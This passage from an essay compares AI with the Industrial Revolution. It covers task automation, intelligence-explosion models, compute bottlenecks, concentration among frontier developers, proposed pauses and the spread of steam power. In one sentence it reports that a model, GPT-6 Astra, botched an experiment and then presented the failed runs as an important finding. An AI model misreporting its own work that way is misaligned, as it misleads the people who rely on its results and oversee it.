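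Cost is another obstacle, though it is likely to be temporary. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 a project. If it spent all of that every time, each accepted project would cost about $950 in AI use, plus the cost of finding out which projects had failed. A freelancer charged $633 on average. But Fable 5 stayed under the limit on most projects, and AI prices are falling quickly.

AI can't yet do that checking reliably. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whereas human judges accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed, which a judge would notice only by opening the model. AI's success at reviewing code may therefore not extend to work that a computer can't easily run and test.

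Epoch AI found similar weaknesses in October 2026, in an earlier round of the tests based on its own staff's work. No model has passed these tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its employees. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every piece of work with that score. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding.

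Fable 5.1 makes acceptable basic charts so reliably that Hong and colleagues dropped them from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates them in its daily work. Until a model is that reliable at a task, a person has to check and repair everything it produces. Once it is, the need for that person can disappear quite suddenly. The power loom's small early effects were also a poor guide to later ones, as with electrification. The loom was hardly faster than a handloom in the first decade of the nineteenth century, but up to seven and a half times as fast by the mid-1820s.

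### Tasks, jobs and all labor

"AI replaces workers" can mean that AI takes over some tasks, entire jobs, or all the work that people could do, and these have very different consequences for growth.

| What AI can take over | Evidence in 2026 | Likely effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Some tasks within a job | Strong for writing code and making simple charts | Limited by the tasks that remain |
| Entire jobs | Weak: young people's hiring has slowed, and AI completes some freelance projects | Larger, if displaced people can do other useful work |
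| All labor, including new tasks | None, though AI now reviews much of the code it writes | Could accelerate, because investment adds workers |

Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast of explosive growth requires something very close to the last row of the table. Their digital workers must be able to do any job that is short of people, and an agent that finishes one freelance project in six can't. But the forecast is conditional on AI that can do most or all human tasks, so the failures of current models don't refute it.

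Jones and Tonetti's argument requires only that people keep doing some essential work for a long time. It can hold even if many jobs are lost, and the GitHub results fit it well. It would fail if AI took over the remaining tasks as quickly as it took over code review at the software company.

Kapoor and colleagues need to assume even less, because they can accept that AI is able to do a job and still argue that organizations will be slow to let it do so. The software company supports them only in part. Its managers had to wait ten months for developers to learn the tools, while factories took decades to adapt to electricity. Clancy's argument doesn't depend on any of the three rows, because he disputes what the British record can prove, not what AI can do.

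Past automation also eliminated entire jobs, including the handloom weaver's, so more losses of that kind wouldn't by themselves distinguish AI from the power loom. If AI were replacing labor in general, though, workers who left occupations exposed to AI would find it already doing the jobs they moved to, and both beginners and experienced workers would fare worse. ADP's records through June 2026 show no sign of experienced workers faring worse.

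## Whether AI can carry on invention without people

The machines of the Industrial Revolution took over spinning and weaving, but not the job of inventing better machines. If AI can do that job, the pace of invention will depend on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one and how long it takes to test new ideas, rather than on how many capable people a society can educate and employ.

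### Engines, coal and iron

Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, and the mines supplied the coal that engines burned. Engines and machine tools helped each other in much the same way. James Watt had the idea for his improved engine in 1765, but nobody could make a large cylinder accurate enough for the piston to fit tightly. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a machine for boring cannon. He then adapted the method to cylinders, and Watt's first commercial engines started work in 1776. One of them blew air into a furnace at Wilkinson's ironworks.

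These loops made coal, iron and power cheaper, but they didn't produce ideas. A better engine could drain a deeper mine, but people still had to work out what was wrong with each design. More than fifty years separated Newcomen's engine from Watt's.

Computer chips are a closer precedent, since better chips run the software that engineers use to design the next ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison and explains how AI could differ. Engineers still did most of the chip design work, but as AI takes over more research tasks, each better model speeds up a larger part of the work on its successor.

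### When research speeds itself up

A developer can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, whereas a better chip design can't be used until a factory makes the chips. AI researchers could also far outnumber human ones. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task lasting up to eight hours. That works out to 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people frontier developers currently employ. The estimate assumes that a model as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

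More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Whether the extra researchers outweigh this difficulty depends on the returns to research, or r, which is the number of times AI software's efficiency doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. If r is 1, doubling that research lets the same chips do twice as much. If r is 2, they do four times as much.

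Suppose AI does all the research and software efficiency has just doubled. The same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research as the last one did, so twice as many researchers finish it in the same time. If r is 2, it takes only 1.41 times as much research, and they finish sooner. If r is 0.5, it takes four times as much, and they need twice as long. In general,

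length of the next doubling ÷ length of the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

The table starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues use as the recent pace of software progress. It assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's work.

| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 months | 9 months | 72 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
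| 1.2 | 4.5 months | 4.0 months | 2.8 months |
| 1.9 | 4.5 months | 3.2 months | 1.2 months |

The last two rows use the lowest and highest central estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which looked at past progress in three areas of AI. The 90% ranges are wide, running from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the range for language models lies entirely above one.

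Ho and Whitfill explain why even these ranges may be misleading. They measured research effort by counting published papers in each area, but ideas cross between areas. Language models, for example, rely on a technique inspired by work in computer vision. When they instead measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing, they estimated that software efficiency tripled each year while research inputs grew about 3.2-fold. That puts r at about 0.96, just on the other side of the threshold. But this measure leaves out research done elsewhere, which OpenAI also benefits from.

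### A tenfold speed-up in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to project what would happen after AI took over all AI research. Their equation is

growth rate of efficiency = constant × efficiency^(λ − β)

λ measures how much faster discovery goes when more researchers work at once, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is λ ÷ β. Across the three areas, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency makes progress about 31% faster, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

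This estimate assumes that r stays at about 1.4 and that neither computing nor data holds research back. It also uses a surprisingly high value of λ. A value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, whereas most models of research assume that researchers partly duplicate each other's work. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. That is still very fast, so the choice of λ matters much less than whether r is above 1.

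Training time is a more serious problem. In the 17-month projection, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but training a frontier model can take three months or more. Developers could avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how much progress that would allow.

The philosopher Toby Ord studies this delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In equations like the one above, efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that this can't happen unless the time needed to go around the loop shrinks towards zero. But a fixed delay still allows very fast progress. If a new generation of AI arrived every three months, and the first four improved efficiency 2-, 4-, 16- and 256-fold, the total gain in a year would be about 33,000-fold.

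### More copies and more capable copies

The usual estimates of r assume that enough mediocre researchers are equal to one brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026) drops this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Efficiency means the amount of research AI can do per unit of computing on tasks it has already mastered, and capability means the share of research tasks it can do at all. Improving only efficiency gives a developer more copies of the AI that all get stuck on the same tasks, while improving only capability spreads the same chips over more tasks. Progress therefore needs returns above one on both efficiency and capability.

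Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52, by comparing growth in software efficiency (about 2.5-fold a year) with growth in AI companies' staff (about 2.4-fold). The return on capability is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. In simulations that drew each input at random from its plausible range, both returns were above one 49% of the time, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out the computing that experiments and training require, so it tests only some of the possible obstacles.

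The figure for capability may be too high. Tadepalli infers it from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and assumes that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. At the recent pace of one doubling every 131 days, people would have only about 8% of their current research work left after a year.

Figures from Anthropic suggest slower progress. Chan and colleagues report that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. If the remainder kept shrinking at that rate, it would halve in about a year. In Tadepalli's formula, this would reduce the return on capability from 3.45 to about 0.96. The two measures of automation differ, and the data cover only five months, but the comparison makes it less safe to assume that capability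 is improving fast enough.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how much AI progress already speeds up AI research. They measure progress with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people if each extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. The company's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out at a compounded 9% a point. Reaching the 15% threshold would have required a more than ninefold increase.

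People probably overestimate their own productivity gains, so the true figure may be below 9%. But an average over those 16 points is weak evidence about the latest models, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that OpenAI found the help worth the computing power.

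### Several fields improving one another

Coal, iron and engines each made the others cheaper during the Industrial Revolution, so feedback loops across industries predate AI. Automating research could make such loops stronger. Better AI software can help design better chips, and those chips can run more AI systems that do research to improve both the software and the chips.

Suppose a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.6% improvement in software and 0.5% in chips, and a 1% improvement in chips leads to a further 0.6% in chips and 0.5% in software. Neither field could keep accelerating alone, because each improvement would lead to a smaller one. But if both improve by 1%, the next improvement in each is 1.1%, and progress speeds up.

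Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive the general condition for explosive growth with any number of research fields, including the effect of a growing economy having more money to spend on research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, if software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors are fully automated, growth goes to infinity within six years unless something outside the model stops it.

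This is a good reply to people who doubt that r is above one for software alone. It also makes the forecast depend on chip factories and laboratories, which change more slowly than code. In Davidson and colleagues' model, tasks that resist automation don't prevent the acceleration if automation advances fast enough, but there is hardly any data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate.

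### Whether more researchers can make up for scarce compute

AI researchers test ideas by training models, and each test uses computing power. If software improves quickly while the number of chips stays the same, a million new AI researchers have to share the chips that a few thousand people used before.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending at AI companies goes to computing. They find that this share cuts the effective return to a third of r under a standard formula in which labor and computing can partly replace each other. Even the estimate of 1.9 for language models would then fall to about 0.63, so progress would slow.

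If labor can't easily replace computing, adding labor can speed up research only up to a limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) discusses a case where the elasticity of substitution between the two is about 0.83, so even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Jones and Tonetti's weak-link formula gives almost the same limit if labor and computing each make up half of research costs. If computing makes up two-thirds of costs, the limit falls below eightfold, and if the elasticity is also 0.5, it falls to 1.5-fold.

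Even if AI research could speed up by at most 30-fold, ten years of progress would fit into four months, so the limit would hardly count as a bottleneck in everyday terms. If the limit were 1.5-fold, automating AI research would be a modest improvement. The argument therefore depends on the size of this limit, which nobody has measured well.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily computing and researchers can replace each other, based on the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during those years. If companies respond to this by using much more computing per employee, the two must be fairly easy to swap. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, high enough for labor to make up for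 scarce computing.

Their second estimate of the elasticity was about zero. It counted how many experiments close to the size of the largest models each company could run. Each such experiment became more expensive because those models kept growing, even though computing became cheaper. An elasticity of zero means that labor and experiments cannot replace each other, so more researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

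Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. This weakens the second estimate more, because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so the data can't show companies running more or fewer of them as prices change. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

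The disagreement depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Researchers already make some predictions this way, and AI might learn to make better ones. But Josephson finds in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that matter most at scale also take the most computing to discover and check. The transformer, the design behind most language models, improves large models much more than small ones, so a company that tested it only on small models could have missed most of its value.

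Training data can also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can produce their own training data by attempting problems and learning which attempts succeed. This is harder in fields where attempts can't be checked quickly.

Some improvements also run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses only half of a chip's capacity, which can become at most twice as efficient. If AI is good at finding such improvements but not at inventing new designs, it could bring fast progress that soon ends.

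### What AI has discovered so far

AI has started to help researchers decide which experiment to run next, a choice that matters because computing is scarce. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave eight open-ended AI research problems to 24 human experts and 20 models. The models designed the experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate AI system wrote and ran the code. This system was the same in every test. The score depended on how much computing a researcher needed to reach a given result.

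Jaffe and Sherburn count a researcher who matches an expert's score with half the computing as twice as good at choosing experiments. This skill makes scarce computing go further, so AI that was much better at it than people would weaken the bottleneck argument. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions in AI research than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. That suggests AI's judgment is improving, though Chan and colleagues say only that it beats people's in some situations. In TasteVal, people chose the problems, and choosing a problem worth solving may be the harder part of research.

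AI has also solved some hard problems outright. Chan and colleagues cite AI systems that found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, and in 2026 a model solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. In both cases people had already stated the problem, but inventors often have to find it first. Watt had to realize that an engine wasted steam by heating and cooling the same cylinder before he could look for a way to avoid the waste.

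AI's direct contributions to its own improvement have been smaller so far. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut the time needed to train language models by 1%. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a major conference, where standards can be lower than for the main program. Research teams still need people who can find out why an experiment went wrong. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

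### Experiments outside the computer

Software and mathematics suit AI unusually well because a computer can check many of the answers. In most other fields, somebody has to try the idea on a material, a machine or a patient. Watt waited 11 years between his idea and a commercial engine. He needed rounder cylinders, and having ideas about steam faster would not have produced them. AI might also have suggested the machine that bored them accurately, but Wilkinson would still have had to build it.

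Suppose a new battery takes one year to design and four years to test. If AI made design instant, the project would take four years instead of five, and an engineer could complete only 25% more projects in a career. AI could help much more by choosing better designs. If it raised the share of designs that pass their tests from one in ten to one in five, the same laboratories would produce twice as many working batteries with tests of the same length.

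*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews evidence on whether AI helps researchers choose well. In drug research, AI helps most with moderately new drugs and in companies whose experts can recognize its false leads. In the natural sciences, researchers who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, but the range of topics they study is nearly 5% narrower. Researchers who were already productive may be more likely to use AI, and more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries.

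AI can also open up neglected topics. After the release of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, biologists did more basic research on proteins whose shapes had been unknown. But AlphaFold2 learned from a large collection of shapes that people had determined by experiment. Few fields have such a collection, and building one means doing the slow physical work that AI would otherwise help avoid.

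Bazzichi and colleagues add an economic reason for caution. If AI helps every company invent faster, a new product earns profits for less time before a rival replaces it. In their model, companies at first use AI to combine ideas from more distant fields, but beyond a certain level of automation they turn to smaller and safer improvements. Total progress can then rise or fall, because each invention adds less but inventions arrive more often.

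Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate first in tasks that a computer can check, such as software, games and mathematics. This acceleration could happen much faster than anything in the Industrial Revolution and still have a limited effect on growth at first, since software is only a small part of American GDP. In medicine, energy and manufacturing, the pace of invention would depend on how many physical tests AI could avoid or run at once. Better simulations could replace some of these tests, but engineers would first have to check the simulations against real tests to know when to trust them.

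## Many small inventors then, a few large AI developers now

During the Industrial Revolution, many British inventors besides the famous ones tried out their ideas on working machines. Today a handful of companies train the most capable AI models and keep most of their methods secret. Having so few developers could speed up the transition, because each can afford enormous experiments, or slow it down, because fewer people are trying different approaches.

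### Mechanics and engineers

James Watt wrote in 1765 that his main difficulty in building engines was the metalwork. Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2012), in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, argue that Britain's advantage lay in the people who could solve such problems. A few major inventors had the big ideas, "tweakers" corrected, adapted and combined them, and skilled workmen built and ran the machines.

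Meisenzahl and Mokyr collected the records of 759 people born between 1660 and 1830, most of whom made small improvements to existing techniques. About a quarter worked in textiles, and the others included instrument makers, canal builders, ironmasters and printers. Of those whose training is known, two-thirds had served an apprenticeship and a quarter had attended university.

Forty percent of the inventors never took out a patent, although in textiles, where rivals could easily copy a machine, only 19% went without one. Patents were expensive before the reforms of the early 1850s, and judges often sided with infringers. Some inventors relied on secrecy instead. Titus Salt never patented his methods for spinning alpaca wool, and became the richest man in Bradford. Others made a living from their reputations. John Smeaton took out only one patent but was in huge demand as a consulting engineer.

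About half of the sample published something or belonged to a scientific or technical society, though only a tenth of the textile inventors did. Meisenzahl and Mokyr treat these shares as minimums because little evidence survives about the more obscure people. They acknowledge that the shares could also be too high, since publishing or joining a society may have brought some people into the sample. They estimate that the whole skilled group numbered in the tens of thousands, most of whom left no record.

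The historian Anton Howes found even more openness among 677 innovators active between 1651 and 1851. According to *Innovators working together* (van Dulken, 2016), at least 83% of them shared their innovations, though the patent system may account for some of the sharing. Howes later expanded his sample to over 1,000 people. Many of them improved industries outside their own trade, and many knew one another (Economics Detective interview with Howes, 2017).

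Howes concludes that people learned from each other to look for improvements, which most people in history never thought of doing. In *Capitalism's Cradle* he compares this attitude to a religion with two commandments, "improve, and pass it on". He admits he can't explain why it took hold in Britain in particular. Innovators could also have been connected because people who already like improving machines tend to seek each other out.

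### The pumping engines of Cornwall

Cornwall's copper and tin mines needed coal from Wales to pump out water, so their owners cared a great deal about how much fuel an engine burned. They judged an engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot on a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) uses these engines to compare invention under a patent with invention shared openly.

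Watt patented his engine in 1769. At first it did twice as much work per ton of coal as the best earlier engines, and later almost three times as much. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged each mine a third of the value of the coal it saved, so a mine that burned 150 tons a year instead of 300 owed them the price of 50 tons a year. They put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801.

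Parliament had extended Watt's steam engine patent to 1800, and it was broad enough to block most rival designs. In 1781 Jonathan Hornblower developed an engine that used the same steam in two cylinders, but he couldn't perfect it without Boulton and Watt's invention, which they refused to license. Several mines built unlicensed engines. Boulton and Watt sued and won in 1799, but they never received another order for a Cornish mine after the patent expired.

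Progress didn't resume when the patent ended. The mine owners enjoyed no longer having to pay Boulton and Watt, and neglected their engines for about ten years. Then in 1811 a group of mine managers hired one of their colleagues, Joel Lean, to publish a monthly report on the design, operation and duty of each engine. At about the same time, Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure pumping engine and let anyone copy it.

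The table combines Nuvolari's figures with an average for 1793 from William Pole's *The Cornish Pumping Engine*.

| Engines | Average duty (millions) | Best duty (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine, 1772 | | 9.5 |
| Watt's engines | 19.6 (Cornwall, 1793) | 26 |
| Cornish engines, about 1821 | 28 | 47 |
| Cornish engines, by 1844 | over 50 | over 100 |

A mine that burned 100 bushels of coal with an average engine in 1793 could do the same pumping with fewer than 40 by 1844. Engineers made the later gains one small change at a time, by raising the steam pressure, enlarging the boilers and reducing heat loss. No single person was responsible for most of these gains, and even Pole, writing in 1844, found it hard to say who had done what.

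Nuvolari explains why competitors were willing to share. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained if the average engine improved. Mines hired engineers for one job at a time, and a good figure in Lean's reports was an engineer's best advertisement. Nobody had a reliable theory of steam, so engineers had to learn from engines that already worked. Cornwall produced only 14 of the 873 British steam-engine patents between 1750 and 1852, and only six came after the reports began.

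It is hard to separate the effects of sharing and high-pressure steam, since the two arrived almost together. Cornish copper mining was also expanding quickly, which gave engineers many new engines to experiment on. If the reports had mainly helped the worst mines catch up, the gap between the average and the best engines should have narrowed, but the best remained almost twice as good as the average. That fits Nuvolari's view that sharing helped the leading engineers explore new designs. The ten idle years after 1800 also suggest that the patent was not the only obstacle to progress. Watt's own contribution was very large, and a patent may have made it worth his while.

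### Who can train a frontier model

A Cornish engineer could test a new valve on an engine that a mine had already paid for, but testing an idea on a frontier AI model can mean training one. A three-month training run on 100,000 chips would cost about $500 million at Erdil and Besiroglu's price of $60,000 for a chip and three years of electricity. One estimate is that final training runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. At that ratio, computing for the whole project would cost about $5 billion.

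Few companies can pay that much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on September 1, 2026, the four highest-scoring models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis were all closed, meaning only their developers had the weights. Computing power may become even more concentrated. Patel predicts that Anthropic and OpenAI alone will have most of the world's compute by 2028.

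The leading companies don't always say what their best models can do, let alone how they built them. OpenAI revealed in September that an unreleased model, more powerful than any it was selling, had proved one of the Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Cornish engineers could read in Lean's reports both how well a rival's engine performed and how it was built. Benchmarks let everyone compare AI models' results, but there is no equivalent of Lean's reports for training methods.

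### Open-weight models and those who adapt them

Secrecy doesn't keep competitors behind for long. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured, for each open-weight model, how long ago a publicly available closed model had first reached its score.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
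| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, was 93 days behind, including the month since its release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real gap is probably longer. But even a year would be short compared with the 31 years Watt held his patent. A single AI company therefore cannot hold back a whole technology as Boulton and Watt did.

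Based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimates a similar lag of about 4.4 months. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Raschka's figures show no such trend, since the most recent model in the table is also the furthest behind.

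Open developers may also depend on the companies they are trying to catch up with. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have weaker models to distill and worse methods to steal. If so, there are fewer independent attempts to build a good model than there are good models. A commenter on the forum LessWrong suggests that Chinese developers are falling behind because American companies have recently made distillation harder. Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't fit this explanation, since its lag at release was a month shorter than its predecessor's.

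Open weights reveal less than Lean's reports did. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the full recipe for its training data. A company can adapt such a model to its own work, but it can't easily find out which choices made the model good.

Many companies adapt open models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for valuable work, but that Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. In *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, Lambert (2026) expects businesses to use open models for customized systems alongside the strongest closed ones. Smaller groups build their own models. A broadcaster in New Zealand makes speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa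 use a model on their phones to identify cassava diseases.

These people are the nearest modern equivalent of Meisenzahl and Mokyr's tweakers, and there may well be more of them than Britain ever had. But what they learn is less likely to improve the technology as a whole. When one Cornish mine improved its boiler, every other mine could use the improvement, but frontier developers can learn little about training their next model from one that diagnoses cassava disease.

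### Large experiments and independent attempts

Concentration should help most when ideas need big tests. Suppose each test takes 10,000 chips for a month. A company with 100,000 chips can run ten tests a month. If those chips were split evenly among a hundred companies, each test would take ten months. Both arrangements produce 100 results in ten months, but the large company can use each month's results to choose the next ten tests, while the small ones get no results until the end. The large company can also put a successful idea into a model that millions of people use, whereas Boulton and Watt installed about two engines a year in Cornwall.

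The more independent developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will try an idea most experts consider a mistake. If each has a 10% chance of trying such an idea, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five developers and over 99% with fifty. In Cornwall, some engineers kept working on two-cylinder engines long after most had settled on Trevithick's design, and Nuvolari thinks this variety helped the district avoid getting stuck with a merely adequate engine.

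The number of companies understates the variety of approaches being tried, because a developer with thousands of researchers can pursue several at once. Automated research could add many more attempts, though copies of one model may all overlook the same idea. For the next few years, the advantage of scale looks larger than the disadvantage of less variety, since the leading companies are improving their models quickly with existing methods. The lack of variety would matter more if those methods stopped producing improvements.

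### Whether a few developers can slow down

It is at least imaginable that someone could slow AI development by persuading five people, which nobody could have done with the improvement of machines in industrial Britain. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to the newsletter *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). It was easy for them to agree because doing so did not commit any of them to a date.

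On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones.

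*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), it estimates that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though it thinks its model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so most of the progress that would have gone into the model still happens.

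In the same model, waiting periods cause much longer delays because they would apply to every new AI model and add up. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

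In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) find that the shorter wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. They explain that a company can continue its research during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. They too used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result doesn't confirm its assumptions.

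Even a complete stop by one company would achieve little on its own. If the leader is three months ahead and stops for a year, its rivals reach the same point after three months and carry on, so the frontier is delayed by at most three months unless the rivals were relying on the leader's work. By the same reasoning, a stop by every American company would delay the frontier by at most the 6 to 12 months by which Amodei thinks they lead China. Chinese developers' use of distillation, which means training on the outputs of other models, would make the delay somewhat longer because they would have no better models to copy.

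That partly answers the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said America can't pause because "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios. Amodei himself calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies say that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together.

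Governments can control a few large AI developers more easily than Parliament could stop mechanics from emigrating. Parekh reports that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days. But keeping a model from customers doesn't stop its developer from using it for research.

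## How fast steam spread and how fast AI is spreading

An AI company can release a new model to millions of customers in a day. Steam engines reached their users one at a time, and more than a century passed between Thomas Newcomen's first engine and any large effect on British productivity.

### Steam's slow spread

Newcomen built his engine in 1712. Nearly fifty years later, Britain still got 14 times as much power from water as from steam, according to a table in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003). James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but it didn't change this balance quickly.

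| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |

Steam power doubled about every 14 years until 1830, and about every 11 years from then until 1870. It drew level with water only around 1830, when engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital. (Some accounts keep water ahead until after 1850, and the records for 1800–1838 are incomplete.)

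Fuel was a large part of the problem. A Newcomen engine burned about 30 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower, and Watt's burned 12.5. (Crafts prints "per year", evidently by mistake.) High-pressure engines eventually cut this to 5 pounds, but they needed much stronger boilers. Cornish mines adopted high pressure decades before textile mills, which found it worthwhile only after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. The yearly costs in the table are for a mill near Manchester, where coal was cheap. Those costs didn't fall between 1800 and 1830, while prices in general did. A mill owner with a good stream therefore had little reason to switch to steam.

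Steam also suited few kinds of work. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services apart from transport used hardly any. The main textile inventions didn't depend on steam, since their inventors designed them for other sources of power.

Steam therefore added little to growth, however fast the number of engines rose. Crafts calculates the contribution of additional engines as

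steam's share of national income × growth of steam horsepower per worker

From 1800 to 1830, income from steam engines was 0.4% of national income, and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to growth of about 0.016 percentage points a year. If horsepower per worker had grown twice as fast, the contribution would still have been only about 0.03 points. Crafts then adds the savings from cheaper steam power and makes the same calculation for railways.

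| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total added to yearly growth in output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
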